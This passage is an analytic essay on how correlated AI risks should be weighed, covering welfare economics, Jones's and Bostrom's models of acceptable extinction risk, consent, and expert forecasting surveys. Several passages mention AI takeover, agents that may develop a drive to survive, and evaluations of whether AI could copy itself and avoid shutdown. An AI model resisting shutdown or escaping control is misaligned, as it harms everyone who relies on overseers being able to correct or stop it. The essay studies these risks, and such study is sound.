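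Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that this sum ignores fair chances. Suppose only one of two people, Ann or Bob, can have a prize worth 4 units of utility. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both produce a total of 4, but the coin toss gives Bob a chance. Preferring the coin toss is an ex ante judgment, one based on people's prospects before the outcome is known. It explains what would be wrong with choosing ten of the 100 people by name and killing them. But everyone has the same 10% risk whether the risks are separate or shared, so Diamond's objection gives no reason to prefer either.

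Judging only by prospects can also lead to odd conclusions. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) imagines that climate change will either help people at high latitudes and hurt people at low ones, or do the reverse. Either result would be much worse than no climate change. But if each person's possible gain makes up for their possible loss, everyone's prospects are as good as before, and someone who looks only at prospects has to call the change harmless.

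The alternative is to judge ex post, by what people have after the uncertainty resolves. A common method adds up the square root of each person's utility, or something similar, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Both cases still score 90, because each person contributes to the sum separately. The method can also rank options against everyone's preferences for no good reason. Suppose one coin toss gives everyone either 4 units or 0. The average is 2, and no inequality can result. But the average square root is only 1, so the method ranks a guaranteed 1.5 units each, whose square root is about 1.22, above the coin toss, even if everyone would rather toss the coin.

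Fleurbaey's solution is to ask, for each possible result, what equal level of utility would be as good as the unequal levels people actually got. He then averages these equal levels over all the possible results. With square roots, the equal level is

[(√*u*₁ + √*u*₂ + … + √*u*ₙ) / *n*]².

The formula gives 1 if all 100 people survive and 0 if nobody does. If 90 survive, it gives 0.9², or 0.81, because it counts the inequality between the living and the dead as a further loss.

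| Case | Average utility | Fleurbaey's measure, with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery kills exactly ten people | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| Separate 10% risks | 0.90 | 0.811 |
| Shared 10% risk | 0.90 | 0.900 |

By this measure the shared gamble is clearly the best of the three. Fleurbaey's reason is that an observer of a shared gamble knows no more than the people facing it, and so has no better-informed judgment to put in place of theirs. An observer of 100 separate risks can't tell who will die, but knows that about ten people will, and that those people would have objected if they had known they would die.

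Fleurbaey admits that his approach has an awkward consequence. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 2 units, and Ann can exchange hers for a coin toss between 4.2 and 0.2. With square roots, the toss is a bad idea if Bob keeps his 2 units but a good one if the same toss also decides Bob's outcome. Bob might even have died centuries ago, so the welfare of the dead can affect which risks the living should take. Fleurbaey answers that it makes some sense to avoid risks that could leave people worse off than their ancestors.

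The best choice may also depend on what people could lose. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares contaminated food that harms either everybody or nobody with food that is sure to harm one person in three. He suggests that an official might care most about avoiding a catastrophe if the victims die, but most about avoiding inequality if they survive with ruinous medical bills. By this reasoning, a shared risk from AI would be worse than separate ones if the harm is death, but better if the harm is poverty. But people can share money afterward, as they do in an insurance pool, so separate losses of income needn't leave anyone poor.

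### Spreading risk equally or avoiding catastrophe

Wanting everyone to bear an equal risk can conflict with wanting to avoid catastrophes, as Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk*. The conflict appears even with two people and one expected death.

| How the risk falls | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
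| Separate risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss for both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A coin toss picks one of them | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Someone who wants equal risks will prefer separate risks to Ann's certain death. Let *u*(*k*) be the value of a result in which *k* people die. This preference then means that

¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1), or *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1).

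But someone who is averse to catastrophes thinks the second death is worse than the first. That means *u*(0) + *u*(2) < 2*u*(1), so nobody can consistently hold both views.

Keeney's result assumes that the risks are separate and that only the number of deaths matters. Flipping a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob dies avoids the conflict, because they face equal risks and never both die. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the analysis to correlated risks and shows when more correlation makes a risk more catastrophic. But nobody could arrange a lottery that limited the deaths from a loss of control of AI.

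The evidence on what people prefer is mixed. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* people with a separate 1/*N* risk for each of them. Most people's answers were consistent with an aversion to catastrophe, which favors the one certain death. But in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies from several fields and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. Preferences about accidents that kill part of a population also may not apply to extinction.

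### Why extinction differs from 100 deaths

Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people had a separate 10% risk of dying. About 800 million would die, which would be the worst disaster in history, but more than 7 billion would survive and could raise the orphaned children, learn from what went wrong, and rebuild. If everyone shared a single 10% risk instead, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be the same, but there would also be a 10% chance that everyone would die and nobody would ever be born again.

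About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, 130 billion more would be born over the next thousand years. A 10% chance of extinction now would prevent 13 billion of those births on average, about 16 times the expected deaths among people alive today. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people never come to exist, since there would be nobody to miss out.

Fleurbaey calls catastrophe avoidance an illusion, but his argument doesn't really apply to extinction. He thinks it attracts people mainly when they worry that a catastrophe would endanger later generations, and he sets that worry aside by assuming that his population already includes everyone relevant, including future people. That population is fixed, though, so it can include a future person who fares badly but not one who never exists because everyone died beforehand.

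### Weighing extinction against longer and richer lives

AI might also save lives or make people much richer, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much extinction risk such gains could justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration. A typical estimate values a year of life in the United States at $250,000, about six times average yearly consumption. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below 10, the growth rate divided by the extinction risk (10% / 1%). The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

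How quickly the multiple rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, the logarithmic case often used for savings, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if they survived, be 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5, and they shouldn't start at all because the multiple is already 6.

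Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 years | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

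When γ is 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than giving them unlimited wealth, because money can add only so much to a year of life. Jones points out that his calculation treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad. He adds that many people feel the two differ, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom, a philosopher, notes that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy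 of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

These limits compare launching immediately with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, it can be the better choice even when the risk is well below the limit. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delays become 2.6 and 11.3 years. If the risk instead stays at 50% however long people wait, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

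Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is ready to deploy, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years, when safety researchers could study the actual system. He doesn't think his models justify any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The 97% limit also applies to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of people killed. Few people would accept such a plan, even if a lottery chose the survivors, so average life expectancy must leave out something they care about. In a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse its perspective as a complete view of ethics, only as a possible part of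 one.

Counting future generations can justify taking more risk if AI makes people live longer. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI doubles life expectancy, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This increase assumes that people would never get those longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine could provide them within a century or two, later generations would lose little by waiting.

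### Consent to a shared gamble

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out consent. A patient can refuse surgery without preventing anyone else from having it, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction.

People would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the odds. With a 3% risk and 10% growth as the only benefit, someone whose risk aversion (γ) is 2 should accept and someone whose γ is 3 should refuse. Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom adds that old or sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. His arithmetic implies that if AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a person with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%.

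Some people with fewer years left don't want to hurry AI development. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes their disagreement about whether to consider people's objections before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Ex ante, each of the 100 people can object to a 10% risk of death, whether the risks are separate or shared. Ex post, separate risks leave about ten people dead, each with a stronger objection than any survivor. A shared gamble leaves either everyone unharmed or no one alive to object. The lack of complaints afterward hardly justifies the gamble,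 because it would excuse a reckless lab as easily as a careful one.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single objector could block a treatment that millions of dying people would gladly risk their lives for. Those people haven't agreed to wait, either. But many people think creating a new danger for others requires a stronger reason than leaving an existing one in place. On that view, a lab needs a stronger justification for building AI that might kill everyone than a government needs for making the lab wait.

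The people who decide may also have different interests from humanity as a whole. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Such people will probably die within decades anyway, while humanity might last much longer.

An AI company could in principle pay people to accept the risk. Jones cites a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American, so fair payment for a 1% risk of death would be about $100,000. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, roughly what the country produces in a year, and the other 96% of humanity would face the same risk. Some people would refuse at any price. In Jones's second model, if γ is 3 and AI doesn't extend lives, even infinite consumption can't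 make up for an extinction risk above 2.6%.

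## How assumptions about correlation divide optimistic and pessimistic forecasters

Two people can agree about every individual's chances and still expect different futures. Suppose Carol and Dan both give each person an 80% chance of doing well out of AI. Carol thinks everyone will share one result, so she sees an 80% chance that everybody does well and a 20% chance that everybody does badly. Dan is certain that 80% of people will do well and 20% will do badly, but he can't tell who. The correlation ρ between people's outcomes is 1 for Carol and effectively 0 for Dan.

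Carol would spend public money on making the bad result less likely, for example through safety research. Like Barak, she sees little need for a safety net. Dan would tax the winners to compensate the losers. Since he expects four winners for every loser, taking $5,000 from each winner would give each loser $20,000.

They would also learn different things from the same news. Suppose that 60% of people who will end up badly off lose a job early on, compared with 20% of people who will end up well off. When a neighbor loses a job, Carol and Dan both raise the neighbor's chance of doing badly from 20% to

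(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%.

Carol raises everyone else's chance to 43% too, while Dan leaves it at 20%. If they then follow a thousand people whose job losses are otherwise unrelated, Carol expects either about 20% or about 60% of them to lose a job. Dan expects about 28%, a result Carol would find very hard to explain.

A mixed final result would prove Carol wrong, but she can always say that early differences in how people fare are temporary. Barak and Scott Alexander both expect some people to have a hard time during the transition, so today's gap between young and experienced workers doesn't refute either of them.

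### Where real forecasters stand

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carol that everyone will share one result, but they expect the bad one unless governments halt AI development. Barak also expects a largely shared result, and he expects a good one if democracy lasts. They can agree about ρ because it doesn't depend on which result is likelier, so learning that outcomes are highly correlated is no reason to be hopeful or afraid. For example, ρ is 1 for someone who sees a 99% chance that everyone will die and a 1% chance that everyone will prosper, and it is still 1 if those chances are swapped.

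Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI will determine everyone's future at once. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both normal and important. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organizations to change how they work. The last step is usually slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They also think people can keep control of AI by fairly familiar means, such as audits and monitoring.

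If they are right, the harms to worry about most include job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality and concentrated power. These fall on some people more than others, which puts Narayanan and Kapoor closer to Dan. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. But slow change doesn't guarantee a low correlation in the long run. Electricity took decades to spread but eventually improved life for nearly everyone who got it.

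AI experts in general seem to divide along similar lines. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while those in the other see it as an agent that may develop its own drive to survive. A faulty tool usually harms the people who depend on it, whereas an agent that nobody can stop could harm everyone. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the sizes of the clusters may not be typical of AI experts.

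Alexander is somewhere between Carol and Dan. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives his probabilities.

| Outcome | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| Once people can no longer stop AI, it wants to eliminate them | 20% |
| If not, humanity permanently loses much of its potential in another way, such as under an abhorrent regime | 30% (24% overall) |
| AI creates an underclass that lasts more than a generation | 20% |
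| The world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it | 40% |
| It would also look like utopia to people today | 20% |

The outcome in the last row is included in the row above it. The other four overall figures add up to 104%, so those outcomes must overlap. For example, an underclass could last for 40 years and still be followed by utopia before 2100.

These numbers imply a high correlation. If everyone does well in the 40% of futures that are utopias, 30% of people do well in the 20% with a lasting underclass, and everyone does badly in the rest, then ρ is about 0.83. If we exclude the futures in which everyone does badly, ρ falls to 0.61, the same as in the opening example without a catastrophe, because broad prosperity is twice as likely as a split in both cases.

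A 20% chance of a lasting underclass is also much more than the "tiny shoreline" Alexander described elsewhere. He thinks such an underclass would exist only from the time AI takes most jobs until much more powerful AI either kills everyone or makes everything plentiful. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and explosive growth begins at about the same time. The underclass would then hardly have time to form. But he also gives a 25% chance that AI will take more than 50 years after AGI to become able to produce a century of technological progress in one year. In that case the underclass could last for two generations.

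Alexander doesn't treat his figures as precise. He admits he may be attached to 20% as his probability of doom partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

### What the pessimists and skeptics disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict important events, tried to find out why forecasts of catastrophe differ so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the study's funder and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

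The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The skeptics had little influence on the concerned group's shift. Six of the concerned group's members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

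Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and the median skeptic worked for 80 hours. Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and suggested that teaching those ideas would help. But people may avoid reading about a danger because they already find it implausible. The skeptics in Rosenberg's study did the reading and hardly changed their minds.

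Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would be better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

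These disputes rested on different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

The gap nearly closed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of them, and the skeptics gave 30%. The list included AI halving the human population, which half of people would survive. So the groups might agree that AI is likely to do terrible harm but disagree about whether everyone would suffer it. But the question also covered more than 900 extra years, and the skeptics expected everything to happen later, so the extra time probably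 explains much of the agreement.

The institute's earlier forecasting tournament, in 2022, is more useful here because participants forecast both catastrophe and extinction over the same period. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of people within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median forecasts for this century. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%. Superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%.

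Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it suggests the experts expected about a quarter of AI catastrophes to kill everyone, and the superforecasters about a fifth. The two groups therefore disagreed a lot about how likely a catastrophe was but very little about whether anyone would survive one. Both differ from Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a takeover would probably leave no survivors. However, a catastrophe with survivors could kill 10% of people or 99%, so these forecasts don't determine ρ.

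### The 2025 and 2026 surveys

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a larger group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panelists' estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, adds September forecasts from four leading AI models.

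| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts are more pessimistic than the experts', but four models whose errors overlap provide less evidence than four independent opinions. Their forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

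The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. That is about 30 times the chance of a catastrophe, and an event of that size could leave nearly everyone unharmed.

Some surveys report much higher odds of catastrophe because they define it more broadly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%, about 70 times the panel's 0.3% by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. That is about $12 for each person on Earth, which most people might not notice, so a high probability of catastrophe may refer to something most people would easily survive.

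Survey answers can also depend on the wording of a question, numbers that people have just seen, and the choice of whom to ask, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. The Forecasting Research Institute has run into this problem. Comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its description of one question, which had asked panelists to predict other people's judgments.

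### Whether anyone asks who will gain

Most surveys ask about humanity or a country as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Respondents could give that answer whether they expected every American to gain a little or expected three quarters to become rich and the rest to be ruined.

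Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and more than half thought the risk of AI worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, though this doesn't show how likely they thought it was. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility on AI developers and governments. They also thought inequality and unemployment had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These answers suggest that experts expect uneven harm, but they don't show how closely different people's outcomes would be correlated.

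*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on distribution. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast several measures for the United States, both overall and for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

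| | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Share of adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |

Economists therefore expect rapid progress to help both the rich and the median household, but the rich more. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast, but median income would be only 7% higher. The poorer nine tenths would own 20% of all wealth instead of 25%. If total wealth grows in step with the economy, they would own about the same amount in both cases, and the richest tenth would get all of the extra wealth.

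This is a much milder future than the ones Alexander and Barak discuss. Even with rapid AI progress, the median forecast for annual growth around 2050 was between 3.5% and 5.3% in every group, far below the 30% that some researchers consider possible. But the medians don't rule out a severe split. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts and found about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force by 2050 if progress is rapid. Because jobs and incomes were forecast separately, we can't tell what the economists think would happen to incomes in those futures. The poorest households could also lose everything without changing the median income.

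Barak's optimism depends on politics as well as economics, and the panel's experts gave some reason to worry about the politics. They estimated that if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The economists' policy preferences fit a belief that the risks fall mostly on individuals rather than on everyone at once. About 72% favored retraining displaced workers, which works best when some occupations are still hiring. Only 14% favored guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 57% of the public.

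Disagreement among experts can itself raise the correlation for anyone who can't tell which expert is right. Suppose one economist is certain that 95% of people will do well, and another is certain that only 35% will. Like Dan, each believes that ρ is 0. A reader who thinks either could be right with equal probability expects 65% of people to do well, give or take 30 percentage points. For that reader,

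ρ = 0.30² / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.40.

If the reader then learns that one person did well, the more optimistic economist becomes more credible, which makes everyone else's prospects look better. So the correlation ρ partly reflects the uncertainty of the person calculating it.

### Why survival would settle so little

If humanity is still here in 2100, that will be only weak evidence that the skeptics in Rosenberg's study were right, because both groups thought it likely. The skeptics gave it a 99.88% chance, and the concerned group gave it 80%. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should then give the skeptics only about a 56% chance (0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80)).

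Survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. Some people doubt that it is evidence at all, because nobody could have lived to observe the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie answered a similar argument with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen and finds that they all missed. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but should still suspect that they meant to miss.

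Dan's forecast is easier to check than Carol's because smaller disasters leave people alive who can observe them. If AI ruins 20% of people, the other 80% can see that it happened, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to confirm that the pessimists were right.

### Betting on a shared outcome

Economists often suggest that people who disagree should bet, since money gives them a reason to be honest. The blog Strange Loop Canon asks how someone who expects AI to end the world could make such a bet. Some people who fear AI answer that they got rich by buying Nvidia shares, but those shares pay off if AI becomes important, whether or not it becomes deadly.

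The blog considers several alternatives, including a bank-issued note that would pay out if AI caused a collapse, but concedes that someone who expects everyone to die without warning has nothing to bet on. Betting on universal wealth has a similar drawback, because the winner collects when extra money is worth very little. Economists therefore have to infer these beliefs from indirect evidence such as interest rates.

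One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest after inflation. Yudkowsky can spend the money now, and Caplan earns a good return if the world survives. But a pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would have no reason to accept such a bet, and the optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay.

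Bets like this are much less useful for a modest risk spread over a century. Suppose a skeptic from Rosenberg's study gave a member of the concerned group $100, to be repaid in 2100 if humanity avoided an existential catastrophe. Ignoring ordinary interest, both would expect to gain from any repayment between $100.12 and $125. Over the 77 years from the study to 2100, even a $25 premium amounts to less than 0.3% a year. Ordinary doubts about whether anyone would repay the loan could easily outweigh that, even though the concerned group thinks a catastrophe is about 170 times as likely as the skeptics do.

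Bets on a split outcome are easier to arrange. Two people could bet on the share of wealth held by the richest tenth or, as in Robin Hanson's proposed insurance, on the share of adults in the labor force. Both people would probably be alive to settle the bet, and the money would still matter to them.

### Evidence that could arrive sooner

Forecasters can also look for events that should happen earlier in one kind of future than in another. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more if it could, and the concerned group less if it couldn't. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage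 points to about 21.5. Questions about progress in many other AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects were weaker tests.

Recent evidence goes against the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters on the institute's panel have since raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040.

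Faster progress is a reason to take the danger more seriously, since the panel's experts think an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. But a forecaster who is right about the speed of progress can still be wrong about its outcome. Fast progress could bring either of Carol's futures sooner, and it could also create a split before governments have time to respond.

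AI may eventually help with this forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Conditional questions can be used to estimate the correlation between people's outcomes. A survey could ask for the chance that a typical American household will be better off in 2050 if a typical Filipino household is, and then for the chance if the Filipino household is worse off. If the answers were 90% and 20%, and both households had the same overall chance of being better off, ρ would be 0.7. Only one of the two answers could be checked against events, because the Filipino household will end up either better off or worse off. But the two answers together would show whether a forecaster thinks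 like Carol or like Dan, which a single forecast of 80% could not.
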